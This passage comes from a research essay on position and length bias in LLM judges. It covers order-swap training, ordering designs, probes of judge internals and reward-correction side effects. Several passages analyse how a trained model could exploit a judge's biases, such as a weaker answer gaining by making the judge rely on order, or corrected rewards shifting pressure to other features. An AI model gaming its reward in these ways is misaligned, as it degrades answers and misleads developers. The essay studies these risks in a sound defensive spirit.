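JudgeBench shows a different pattern, with the remaining sensitivity mainly to position. The judge kept its verdict on 79.0% of pairs when the letters moved, but on only 45.5% when the positions moved. Some of the JudgeBench figures don't fit together, including the 58.3% for the trained swap. The figures for the two separate tests do fit together, to within a tenth of a point, so the large difference between them is probably real.

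On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the judge was about as stable under the separate changes as under the swap used in training. Training on one swap can therefore make a judge stable under other changes too.

It is unclear how much of this comes from training, because Zheng and colleagues did not report the untrained model's results on the separate tests. Under the ordinary swap, that model was consistent on only 22.6% of PreferenceBench pairs. If it was consistent on 30% when only the letters moved, then the trained model's 62.8% is a large improvement that carried over to a new transformation, but if it was consistent on 70%, training made this sensitivity worse. Few prompts list answer B above answer A, so a developer who always puts A first might reasonably not care about this sensitivity.

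Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the judge's instructions and measured the spread in how often it found the correct answer under each of the two letters. On MT-Bench the spread was 0.364 for the untrained judge, 0.019 for the trained one, and 0.025 for the trained one with new instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because the new instructions explicitly told the judge to ignore order and labels. The spread is also a net measure, so opposite errors can cancel out. Under the original instructions it was only 0.019 even though the trained judge flipped on 12% of pairs.

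Other parts of a prompt have an order too, including the scoring criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when judges score answers against a rubric, reordering the rubric changes the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias on average, changes its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Swapping the candidates would not reveal this, because the rubric stays the same.

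### Three or more candidates

Two candidates can appear in only two orders, so the swap test covers both. Three candidates can appear in six orders and four in 24, so training and testing usually use only a sample of the orders, and the choice of sample matters.

PA-GRPO's results on multiple-choice questions give some evidence that invariance transfers to orders not used in training. For questions with four options, Zheng and colleagues trained on five orders and tested on all 24. They measured consistency as the share of orders that produce the model's most common answer. On TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, consistency rose from 68.9% to 77.9% when the original and trained models both answered without reasoning first. If the five trained orders had started at the average and become perfectly consistent, and nothing else had changed, consistency would have reached only 75.4%. Results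 on the other two tests also exceeded the ceilings calculated this way, so some of the improvement must have come from untrained orders. Part of it may reflect better knowledge of the answers, since accuracy also rose.

The five trained orders were four rotations and one reversal. A rotation moves the last option to the front and shifts the others along, so a full set of rotations puts every option in every position once. Yuan and Yuan (2026) show in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that this does not cancel all order effects.

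Take three candidates, x, y and z. Suppose a judge gives y a score of 7.2 and z a score of 5 in every order. It gives x a score of 9 when x appears anywhere before y, and 6 otherwise, perhaps because x seems repetitive after y. These numbers are invented:

| Order | Score for x | Score for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 9 | 7.2 | x |
| y, z, x | 6 | 7.2 | y |
| z, x, y | 9 | 7.2 | x |
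| **Average of these rotations** | **8** | **7.2** | **x** |
| z, y, x | 6 | 7.2 | y |
| y, x, z | 6 | 7.2 | y |
| x, z, y | 9 | 7.2 | x |
| **Average of these rotations** | **7** | **7.2** | **y** |

Rotating the list x, y, z and rotating its reverse both put each candidate in each position exactly once, but the two sets of orders produce different winners. Candidate x comes before y in two of the three rotations of the original list, but in only one of the three rotations of the reversed list.

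Yuan and Yuan call the part of this effect that survives rotation a precedence cycle. In its pure form, x gains from preceding y, y gains from preceding z, and z gains from preceding x. Every rotation of x, y, z satisfies two of those three conditions, and every rotation of the reversed list satisfies one. Rotating the list therefore leaves the total unchanged, while reversing it does not.

This also creates a problem for audits. Imagine a judge that picks x in all three rotations of x, y, z and picks y in all three rotations of the reversed list. Anyone who checks only the rotations of x, y, z will find perfect agreement, although reversing the list always changes the winner. Yuan and Yuan prove that this is exact for a wide class of averaging schemes:

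variation the audit detects + variation left after averaging = total variation due to order

when the audit and the average use the same orders. Whatever the averaging fails to remove is precisely what the audit fails to detect. The same reasoning applies to training, though they did not test it. If a reward checked agreement only across rotations, a judge with a pure precedence cycle would earn full marks.

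The remedy is to choose orders that include their own reversals. With four candidates w, x, y and z, one such set is:

- w, x, z, y
- x, y, w, z
- y, z, x, w
- z, w, y, x

The third order reverses the first, and the fourth reverses the second. Each candidate still occupies each position once, and each pair of candidates is adjacent exactly twice. This is a Williams design, which statisticians developed in the 1940s, and it uses the same four calls as rotation. With an odd number of candidates, getting all of these properties requires twice as many calls as candidates, so three candidates need all six orders.

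Yuan and Yuan compared the schemes on RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four answers. They ran five judges on 500 items in all 24 orders, so they could calculate exactly how much of the variation each scheme left:

| Judge | Variation left by rotation | Variation left by Williams design | Accuracy: one order / rotation / Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3% | 4.9% | 83.9 / 86.8 / 87.8 |
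| Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 82.2 / 84.5 / 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 49.1 / 61.9 / 62.0 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 10.8% | 5.6% | 55.1 / 65.6 / 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.7% | 5.0% | 42.8 / 51.6 / 52.6 |

Rotation already removes around 90% of the variation and brings most of the gain in accuracy, so a developer who relies on it loses little. The Williams design is still worth using because it requires nothing extra. Among the items that depended on order, it reduced Llama's flips from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised accuracy by only 0.06 points, so here too greater stability brought almost no improvement in correctness.

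The mathematics is better supported than the explanation of the measurements. Yuan and Yuan specified eight tests in advance, and five failed, including the one meant to confirm that precedence cycles cause rotation's losses. Their judges also answered with only a letter, without the written reasoning that J1, J4R and PA-GRPO use.

PA-GRPO's training recipe fits the theory. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the reversed order to the four rotations improved results on multiple-choice questions. They attribute this to rotations mostly leaving the same options next to each other. A reversal also keeps the same neighbours together, but it changes which of the two comes first. Training on all 24 orders further raised majority-vote accuracy on TinyMMLU only from 75.0% to 77.0%, with nearly five times the compute.

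### Learned and built-in invariance

Researchers in image recognition have studied for years whether a network that learns an invariance from examples keeps it on unfamiliar data. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of making a small network recognise handwritten digits rotated by any number of quarter turns. The first trained the network on rotated images, which is data augmentation. The second also penalised differences between the network's raw outputs for an image and its rotated copy. The third built the invariance into the network's structure.

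| Network | Accuracy | Difference in raw outputs after rotation | Similarity of the image regions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The augmented network was nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance. Unlike that network, it relied on different parts of a digit at each angle, as though it had learned four separate recognisers that usually gave the same answer.

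Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even with slight blending. The invariance of the other two networks held up under much heavier blending.

Training a judge on both orders with correct labels is a form of augmentation, and rewarding agreement resembles the penalty, although the reward compares final verdicts rather than raw outputs. If judges behave like these networks, a judge could pass the swap test on familiar material by learning what to do in each order separately, then start changing its verdicts when the order is swapped on unfamiliar material. But the networks had only about 230,000 parameters and learned from 10,000 small images. A language model starts with far more general knowledge, so I don't expect its invariance to break down as easily.

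The penalty lowered accuracy by six points. Moskalev and colleagues trace this to a general loss of sensitivity. They prove that minimising the penalty cannot increase a simple linear network's maximum sensitivity to its input, and the larger networks they trained with the penalty became less sensitive to every kind of change. A judge could likewise become stable by responding less to everything, including quality. PA-GRPO's accuracy gains show that this was not the main effect of its training.

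Other studies disagree about how well learned invariance holds on unfamiliar data. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) found that augmented networks were stable on familiar data but could fail on new data, where results varied much more between training runs. Two judges trained the same way might therefore look alike on a benchmark and behave differently elsewhere. By contrast, *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that augmented networks kept much of their invariance to rotation on unfamiliar images, and that the advantage of built-in invariance was small compared with the gap between trained and random networks.

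The most relevant recent study is *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognise three-dimensional objects after small shifts, rotations or changes of scale, then tested them on larger changes of the same kind. The learned invariance extended well beyond the training range. But the transformers needed more examples to learn combinations, such as shifting and rotating together, and did much worse with transformations that distort angles. How far a learned symmetry extends seems to depend on how well the transformation suits the network, and nobody has established how well swapping long answers in a prompt does.

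Learned invariance also tends to be approximate. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures whether a network's output turns with its input. Augmentation reduced a simple model's error from 1.40 to about 0.05, while a built-in symmetry reduced it to 0.0000003. In a more complex model, augmentation did not help.

A model with built-in invariance to order can still be biased by the letters that label the options. Yuan and Yuan measured this effect in their own variant of PINE, which was exactly invariant as long as each option kept its text. But when the prompt assigned letters by position, so that reordering the options also changed their letters, the model's answers changed 32% to 60% of the time.

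## Is the position preference still present inside the trained judge?

No published study appears to have compared the same judge's internals before and after order-swap training to see whether the position preference remains. Researchers have looked inside many judges, and some have found components that carry position bias. This existing work suggests how to make that comparison and which results would be easy to misread.

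### Removed or cancelled?

Suppose a judge has an order term of 0.6 on some pair, and training brings it down to 0.1. Whatever pulled the judge towards the first slot may have become weaker. Alternatively, the pull may be as strong as ever, while a later part of the model now pushes the other way with a strength of 0.5. The judge's log-odds are the same in both cases, so no test of its verdicts on that pair can tell them apart. (If training had left the order term at 0.6 and merely outweighed it with a larger content term, the log-odds would show that.)

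It matters whether training removed the position preference or only offset it, because an offsetting preference cancels the original only where the two are equally strong. They may not be on unfamiliar material, and later training could change one without the other. The trained PA-GRPO judge may already be an example, since on PreferenceBench it flipped much more often when only the letters or only the positions moved.

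### What a judge has to represent

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

Researchers study activations in two main ways. They can train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activations, without changing the model. They can also intervene, changing the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes. For example, they can delete one component's contribution (ablation), copy in activations from another prompt (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

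A probe that can detect which candidate came first from inside a swap-trained judge would not show that the position bias had survived. Even a perfectly fair judge has to represent which candidate is where, because it must change its letter after a swap to keep the same winner. A test for the bias has to measure whether that information changes which candidate wins.

For a judge that answers immediately, this distinction has an exact form. Let h(a,b) be the activations just before the verdict, after the model's last processing step, when a comes first. The model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of these numbers. Let w be the weights for "A" minus the weights for "B", so that the log-odds of "A" over "B" are w·h(a,b). Then

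d = w·(h(a,b) − h(b,a))/2

p = w·(h(a,b) + h(b,a))/2

The sum in the second formula keeps everything that stays the same when the candidates trade places, such as the topic of the question and any signal in favour of the first slot. Only the part of the sum that lies along w affects the verdict. A probe can use other weights, so it can find a signal that has no effect on the verdict. The formula also shows that training could in principle shrink p by adjusting w without changing any earlier layer.

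### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, asked whether a probe could tell from one order alone if the verdict would change in the other. They tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a one-letter verdict. The probe used only the activations recorded just before that letter. The researchers ran the other order only to label which verdicts flipped.

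They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen flipping pair as riskier than a randomly chosen stable pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained a predictor on simpler signals: the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two letters, the lengths of the answers, and which answer it chose.

| Judge | Flip rate on JudgeBench | AUC of simpler signals | AUC of probe | AUC of probe on MT-Bench |
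|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

Shaik and colleagues trained the probes on JudgeBench, then froze them and ran them on MT-Bench to produce the MT-Bench column, so whatever the probes detect is not specific to one benchmark. The flips are unlikely to be due to chance, because repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the candidates changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

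These results don't show that the probe detects position bias. A verdict flips when the order term is larger than the content term. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting close comparisons, even if the order term were the same on every pair.

There is some evidence that the order term varies. If it were constant, the log-odds in one order would identify every flip. With a constant pull of p towards the first slot and an order-independent preference of d for the answer in that slot, the log-odds are p + d, and the pair flips exactly when they lie between 0 and 2p. The simpler signals included both the score gap and the chosen answer, yet for Llama they predicted flips barely better than guessing. This argument is weaker for judges that reason before answering, because their score gap reflects reasoning that might have come out differently in the other order.

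Shaik and colleagues say that their probes show what one can predict from the activations, not what the judge uses. Repeating the experiment on a swap-trained judge wouldn't settle whether the position preference is still there. If the probe stopped working, the preference might have disappeared, or there might be too few flipped verdicts left for the probe to learn from.

### Finding the components that carry the bias

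Interventions give stronger evidence. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on 41 judges to find the attention heads behind position bias. Attention heads move information from one part of the text to another. Deleting the contribution of the most influential heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Deleting the contribution of heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others.

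A small set of heads causes part of the position bias, and mostly the same heads matter on different material. But roughly half of the bias remained. A study that checked only these heads in a trained judge could find them inactive and miss the remaining bias.

Length bias was easier to remove. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's activations that tracked length, and deleting it took their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels did not change, so removing a bias, like removing flips, doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

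In the patching experiment, copying in activations from a prompt with the two answers swapped could change the verdict, starting at a median of 58% of the way through the model. This doesn't measure bias, because even a fair judge should return the other letter when the answers trade places. It does show roughly where in the model the letter is chosen, which is useful for knowing where to look.

The paper also warns about a common shortcut, which is to add up each component's direct contribution to the final output instead of deleting components one at a time. In these judges, the two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.31, probably because 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through later components before reaching the verdict. The shortcut could therefore miss a position preference that survived in the early components of a trained judge.

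Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging both orders lowered the mean accuracy of 50 judges from 48.3% to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more attractive answer is the worse one. They attribute the drop to position bias having partly masked length bias. A judge that chooses by position is right about half the time, which on these pairs was better than choosing by the answers themselves.

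A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Length alone predicts the right answer well on this benchmark, so the researchers also removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The activations contained information that could have supported better verdicts, but the verdicts did not reflect it. A judge can therefore encode position without using it to pick the winner, and can encode something close to quality while still picking the worse answer.

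### Seven other biases

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, so answer order could not be one of the seven biases they tested. They added cues that should not affect the score, concerning the answer's supposed source, its length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. For example, a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.56 points on average.

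They then compared the activations with and without each cue, in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. About three to five directions captured most of the difference for each bias. Pushing a clean answer's activations along the main direction reproduced the biased score, and pushing a cued answer's activations the opposite way brought its score close to the original. Random pushes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. Pushing along the direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of using the right one, but more than a random push, so the biases seem to overlap somewhat.

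This shows that the directions can change scores, but not that the cues normally act through them. A cue could lower a score in some other way, and intervening on the directions could still raise it again. Xu, Li and colleagues therefore claim only "interventional sufficiency".

Their predictions also distinguish whether the judge encodes a cue from whether the cue changes its score. A classifier could tell cued answers from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.97, even when the score had not changed. Predicting whether the judge would lower the score was harder. A simple predictor based on the bias directions reached an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three unseen ones, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The 0.97 alone could therefore lead readers to overestimate how much the cues influenced the scores.

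### A precedent from word embeddings

Swap training targets the same quantity that the swap test measures, so the test could miss any bias that remains. A similar problem arose with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how close it was to either end of a line from "she" to "he", and developed methods to move words such as "nurse" closer to the middle.

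By that measure, the methods worked. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original lean into two groups, without gender labels. The groups still matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time with the first debiasing method and 85.6% with the second, compared with nearly 100% without debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

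One objection is that a system may not use information that can be recovered from it. An embedding makes no decisions, so Gonen and Goldberg showed only what a later system could pick up from one. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) cites evidence that bias measured in embeddings does not track the bias of systems built on them. The objection is stronger for judges, because a judge needs to represent position to do its job.

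Orgad and colleagues studied models that do make decisions. They trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and measured how strongly its gender gaps correlated with the gender balance of each occupation. Training on gender-balanced data reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. They then froze the model and retrained only its final layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation returned to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of a model never trained on balanced data, which suggests that most of the improvement had been in the final layer.

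The result was more encouraging on a task where the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The researchers added copies of the training examples with male terms replaced by female ones, much as swap augmentation adds copies with the answers exchanged. The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.63 points to 2.30. Retraining the final layer on the original data raised it only to 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the model trained without the copies. Training on altered copies can therefore change more than the final layer, although nobody knows whether this holds for answer order.

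Retraining on biased data can also create a bias that wasn't there before, so the useful comparison is with a model that was never debiased, as in both experiments.

### Similar outputs, different activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train models not to agree with users' wrong opinions. One trains the model to give the same response whether or not the prompt includes the opinion. The other trains the model's activations to match across the two prompts. Both reduced the agreement about equally. But in Gemma 3 4B, the first method made the activations for the two prompts less alike as training went on.

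This shows that a model can learn to respond as if a cue were absent while still processing the prompt differently when the cue is present. It does not show that the bias survived, because a model could represent the user's opinion more distinctly and still give it no weight. The activation method also can't be applied directly to order, because a fair judge must return different letters for the two orders, which requires different activations.

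### The missing comparison

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model for a before-and-after study. Zheng and colleagues have already trained it with PA-GRPO, on pairs where its verdict flipped when the order was swapped. The three studies of judge internals all include a Llama model of the same generation and size, so the new study could build on much of their work.

Mukherjee and Sitaram came fairly close to such a study. They included JudgeLM-7B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with swapped copies, in their panel, but did not compare it with the model it started from. They also fine-tuned a 24B judge, but compared only its accuracy before and after, not its internals.

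The study could begin by measuring the order and content terms of both versions on pairs that neither had trained on. Researchers would then find the heads that cause the position bias in the untrained judge, and delete the contribution of those same heads in the trained one. Suppose these heads supply the whole original pull of 0.6, the content term starts at 0.4, and contributions simply add up. The possible results would be:

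| What training did | Content term after training | Order term after training | Order term after deleting the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened the pull | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added a counterweight | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Strengthened the content term | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

If training added a counterweight, deleting the original pull toward the first slot would leave the judge favouring the second. Real results would be less clear, since the heads in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study accounted for only about half of the bias and components interact. The bias could also have moved to other heads, so the researchers would need to search the trained judge again, preferably on unfamiliar material where some flips return.

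Any training changes a model's activations, so the study would also need a control copy of the judge, trained on the same pairs for equally long but with each pair in only one order. Researchers could then retrain the final layer of the swap-trained judge, and of a judge that never had the bias if they can find or build one, on data that favour the first slot. This would show whether the bias returns more easily in the swap-trained judge. A model with built-in invariance would not work for this comparison because it cannot learn the bias.

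The same design could test for length bias. If deleting the length direction changed the content term by the same amount before and after swap training, the training would have left that bias unchanged. A larger change after training would suggest that the judge now relied more on length.

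## Does suppressing one bias strengthen another?

Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. Researchers have seen this in image classifiers and in a language model trained with a length penalty, but not yet with position bias. Suppressing position bias is less likely to strengthen another bias directly, because order differs from length and style, but a judge's other preferences can still affect its verdicts more once it ignores order.

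### How one bias can hide another

The problem first drew attention in image recognition. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built pictures of cars in which the type of car usually matched both the background and a nearby object. A city car, for example, typically stood in an alley beside a fire hydrant. A classifier could use either clue as a shortcut, and methods that reduced its reliance on one often increased its reliance on the other.

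Sometimes the second bias only appears to grow. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple classifier that adds up a genuine signal and several shortcuts. The same arithmetic works for a judge. Suppose quality adds 2 to the content term in favour of the better answer, while length and citations each add 3 in favour of whichever answer has more of them. Training then removes the preference for citations. The numbers are invented:

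| The better answer is | Content term in its favour, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| longer, with more citations | 8 | 5 |
| longer, with fewer citations | 2 | 5 |
| shorter, with more citations | 2 | −1 |
| shorter, with fewer citations | −4 | −1 |

The judge now fails when the better answer is shorter but has more citations, because its bias toward citations used to offset its bias toward length. Its weight on length is still 3. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse (here it improves from −4 to −1), though particular groups of cases can get worse. Not every shortcut has to be removed, since the judge always picks the better answer once quality outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

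Position bias can hide a length bias in a similar way, as Mukherjee and Sitaram suggested for their judges on LLMBar.

Suppressing one bias can also actually increase a judge's reliance on another feature. Alavi's model assumes that shortcuts are related only through the right answer, but surface features are often also correlated with one another. Suppose a judge learns to predict quality by linear regression, with a weight of 0.3 on length and 0.2 on confident wording, and the two features are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5. If developers retrain the judge without access to length, its weight on confident wording rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, because confident wording now partly stands in for length.

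### What can happen when a reward is corrected

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study what happens when developers remove a bias from a reward and then train a language model on the corrected reward. They start with a reward model, which scores each answer, and apply a correction that makes the score depend less on one surface feature. A typical correction estimates how much length contributes to the score and subtracts that amount. A language model is then trained with reinforcement learning to write answers with high corrected scores.

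They compare the resulting model with one trained on the uncorrected reward, asking whether the true quality of its answers changed and whether any other irrelevant feature changed:

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stayed the same | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
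| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues group these outcomes into four regimes, counting contaminated success as success and combining the two kinds of substitution. A fifth regime covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction based on human preferences might succeed where one based on LLM verdicts fails.

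Substitution includes any change in another irrelevant feature, in either direction, so a length correction that also made the model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) would count as a "contaminated" success.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer.

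The reason is that the audit set contains other answers than the ones the trained model will write. With the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, the ideal trained model writes an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y given x) × exp(reward of y / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing a length term with weight c therefore changes the average of any feature j by

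−c × covariance(j, length) / β

The covariance is measured over the starting model's own answers. If its longer answers tend to be more hedged, length and confidence have a negative covariance, and removing the reward for length makes the model sound more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses four starting models that differ only in such covariances. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, where c and β are both 1 and true quality is correctness:

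| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and audit set, so the audit scores don't differ between rows. A second theorem shows that the outcomes can be told apart by measuring true quality and the other irrelevant features in answers from the models trained with and without the correction.

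The first theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. An audit set whose answers closely resemble the trained model's own should be much more informative than the worst case in the proof.

### Shorter answers, worse answers

Lamparth and colleagues also tested this in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a length penalty:

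reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. They used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The averages at the two extremes were:

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
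| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, which fits their definition because confidence rose and accuracy fell. But the definition doesn't require that one change caused the other. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, so I suspect that much of the harm came directly from the pressure to be brief. The length penalty of eight points per 100 tokens was heavy, since Zhou and colleagues found that the same reward model scored better answers about nine points above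 worse ones on average.

A correlation between two features also doesn't guarantee that suppressing one will strengthen the other. In 14,375 answers to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests penalising length could increase sycophancy, but their measure of sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

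### What developers would need to report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in rewards or preference training, and none reported enough evidence to certify success by the review's standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the review's own re-tests. Another 12 reported better answers but did not track side effects as the standard requires, and the remaining 13 did not measure whether the resulting model's answers improved. Some of the methods probably worked, but the evidence in their papers can't rule out the alternatives.

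One re-tested correction, which adjusts a reward model's scores for length after training, worked less well than it first appeared to. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a developer choosing the best answer compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. This is evidence of a poorly fitting correction more than of one bias replacing another.

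For anyone claiming to have removed a bias, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following:

- Use the corrected reward to train a model or select among its answers, and measure the results on those answers.
- Track features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Their longer list also includes formatting, hedging and position effects.
- Report how the correction changed the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but doubles the pull on the model relative to the penalty for moving away from its starting point.
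- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different lineages.
- If quality falls, try a partial correction. If that improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

Even a developer who does all this can only rule out substitution among the features measured.

### Does the same thing happen with order?

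Lamparth and colleagues' argument applies to features of answers, and display order isn't one. A model can learn to write longer answers, but it can't learn to make its answers appear first. If the training code randomises the order, position bias gives the model almost nothing to exploit, so removing the bias doesn't shift optimisation pressure to length.

Randomised order is also unrelated to length, style and quality. In the regression example, removing a feature that is uncorrelated with the others would shift no weight to them. Any substitution would therefore have to come from how developers train the judge or use it afterwards.

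Rewarding a judge for agreement between the two orders during training could replace position bias with another bias, because such rewards favour any stable cue, such as length, over guessing. This is an inference from the reward formulas. Consistent errors rose after training with J4R and PA-GRPO, which fits the inference, but the rise could also come from ordinary mistakes on hard pairs where the verdict used to flip. To test the inference, researchers could train two copies of a judge on the same pairs, one with a reward for agreement and one without, and compare how much length affects each copy's content term. No published study appears to have done this.

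The other possibility is that developers use an order-stable judge as a reward because its verdicts look reliable. There is evidence for parts of this chain. A judge with low position bias can still have a substantial length bias. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, o4-mini changed 9% of its correct verdicts when the answers were swapped, but 31% when the worse answer was made longer. Lamparth and colleagues also cite earlier findings that rewards correlated with length produce wordier models. But no experiment has used the same judge as a reward before and after its order-swap training and compared the answers of the resulting language models.

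The effect would not always favour longer answers. Soumik found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured answers padded with extra text, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

Even if order-swap training leaves a judge's length bias exactly as it was, the bias can have more influence on a model trained with that judge. Suppose the judge compares each of the model's answers with a reference answer in random order. With content term d and order term p, the model's answer wins with probability

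½ [σ(d + p) + σ(d − p)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose the model's answer is as good as the reference but longer, which gives d = 0.5. If p = 2, it wins 55% of the time. If training removes the order term, it wins 62% of the time. The bonus for extra length has more than doubled, from about 5 points above an even chance to 12, although the judge's taste for length hasn't changed.

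The same happens to the bonus for quality. Removing position bias makes the judge's verdicts reflect everything in its content term more clearly, so a model trained on them should improve faster where the judge is right and also pick up the judge's remaining biases faster. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, but this would not cancel the effect if each reward is a single win or loss, because the spread hardly changes when wins and losses are about equally common.

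The formula also implies a minor exception to the claim that models can't exploit position bias. With d = −1, an answer wins 27% of the time if p = 0 but 45% if p = 3. A model with a weaker answer could therefore gain if the answer somehow made the judge rely more on order, because a verdict decided by order is close to a coin toss. I know of no evidence that any model has learned to do this, and order-swap training would make it harder.

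### Training against several biases at once

If removing one bias may strengthen another, an obvious remedy is to target several at once. Two papers on training judges report encouraging results, but neither establishes whether other biases changed.

Yang and colleagues varied the order, length, formatting, reasoning style and source model in FairJudge's debiasing examples. The 8B version's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. The debiasing stage added about one point of that gain, since agreement would have been 75.7% without it. The stage added 3.4 points on the paper's own benchmark.

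These gains are evidence that suppressing one bias did not greatly strengthen another harmful one on this material, because replacing one damaging bias with another should not improve agreement. But Yang and colleagues don't report the size of each bias before and after training, so a smaller increase could have gone unnoticed.

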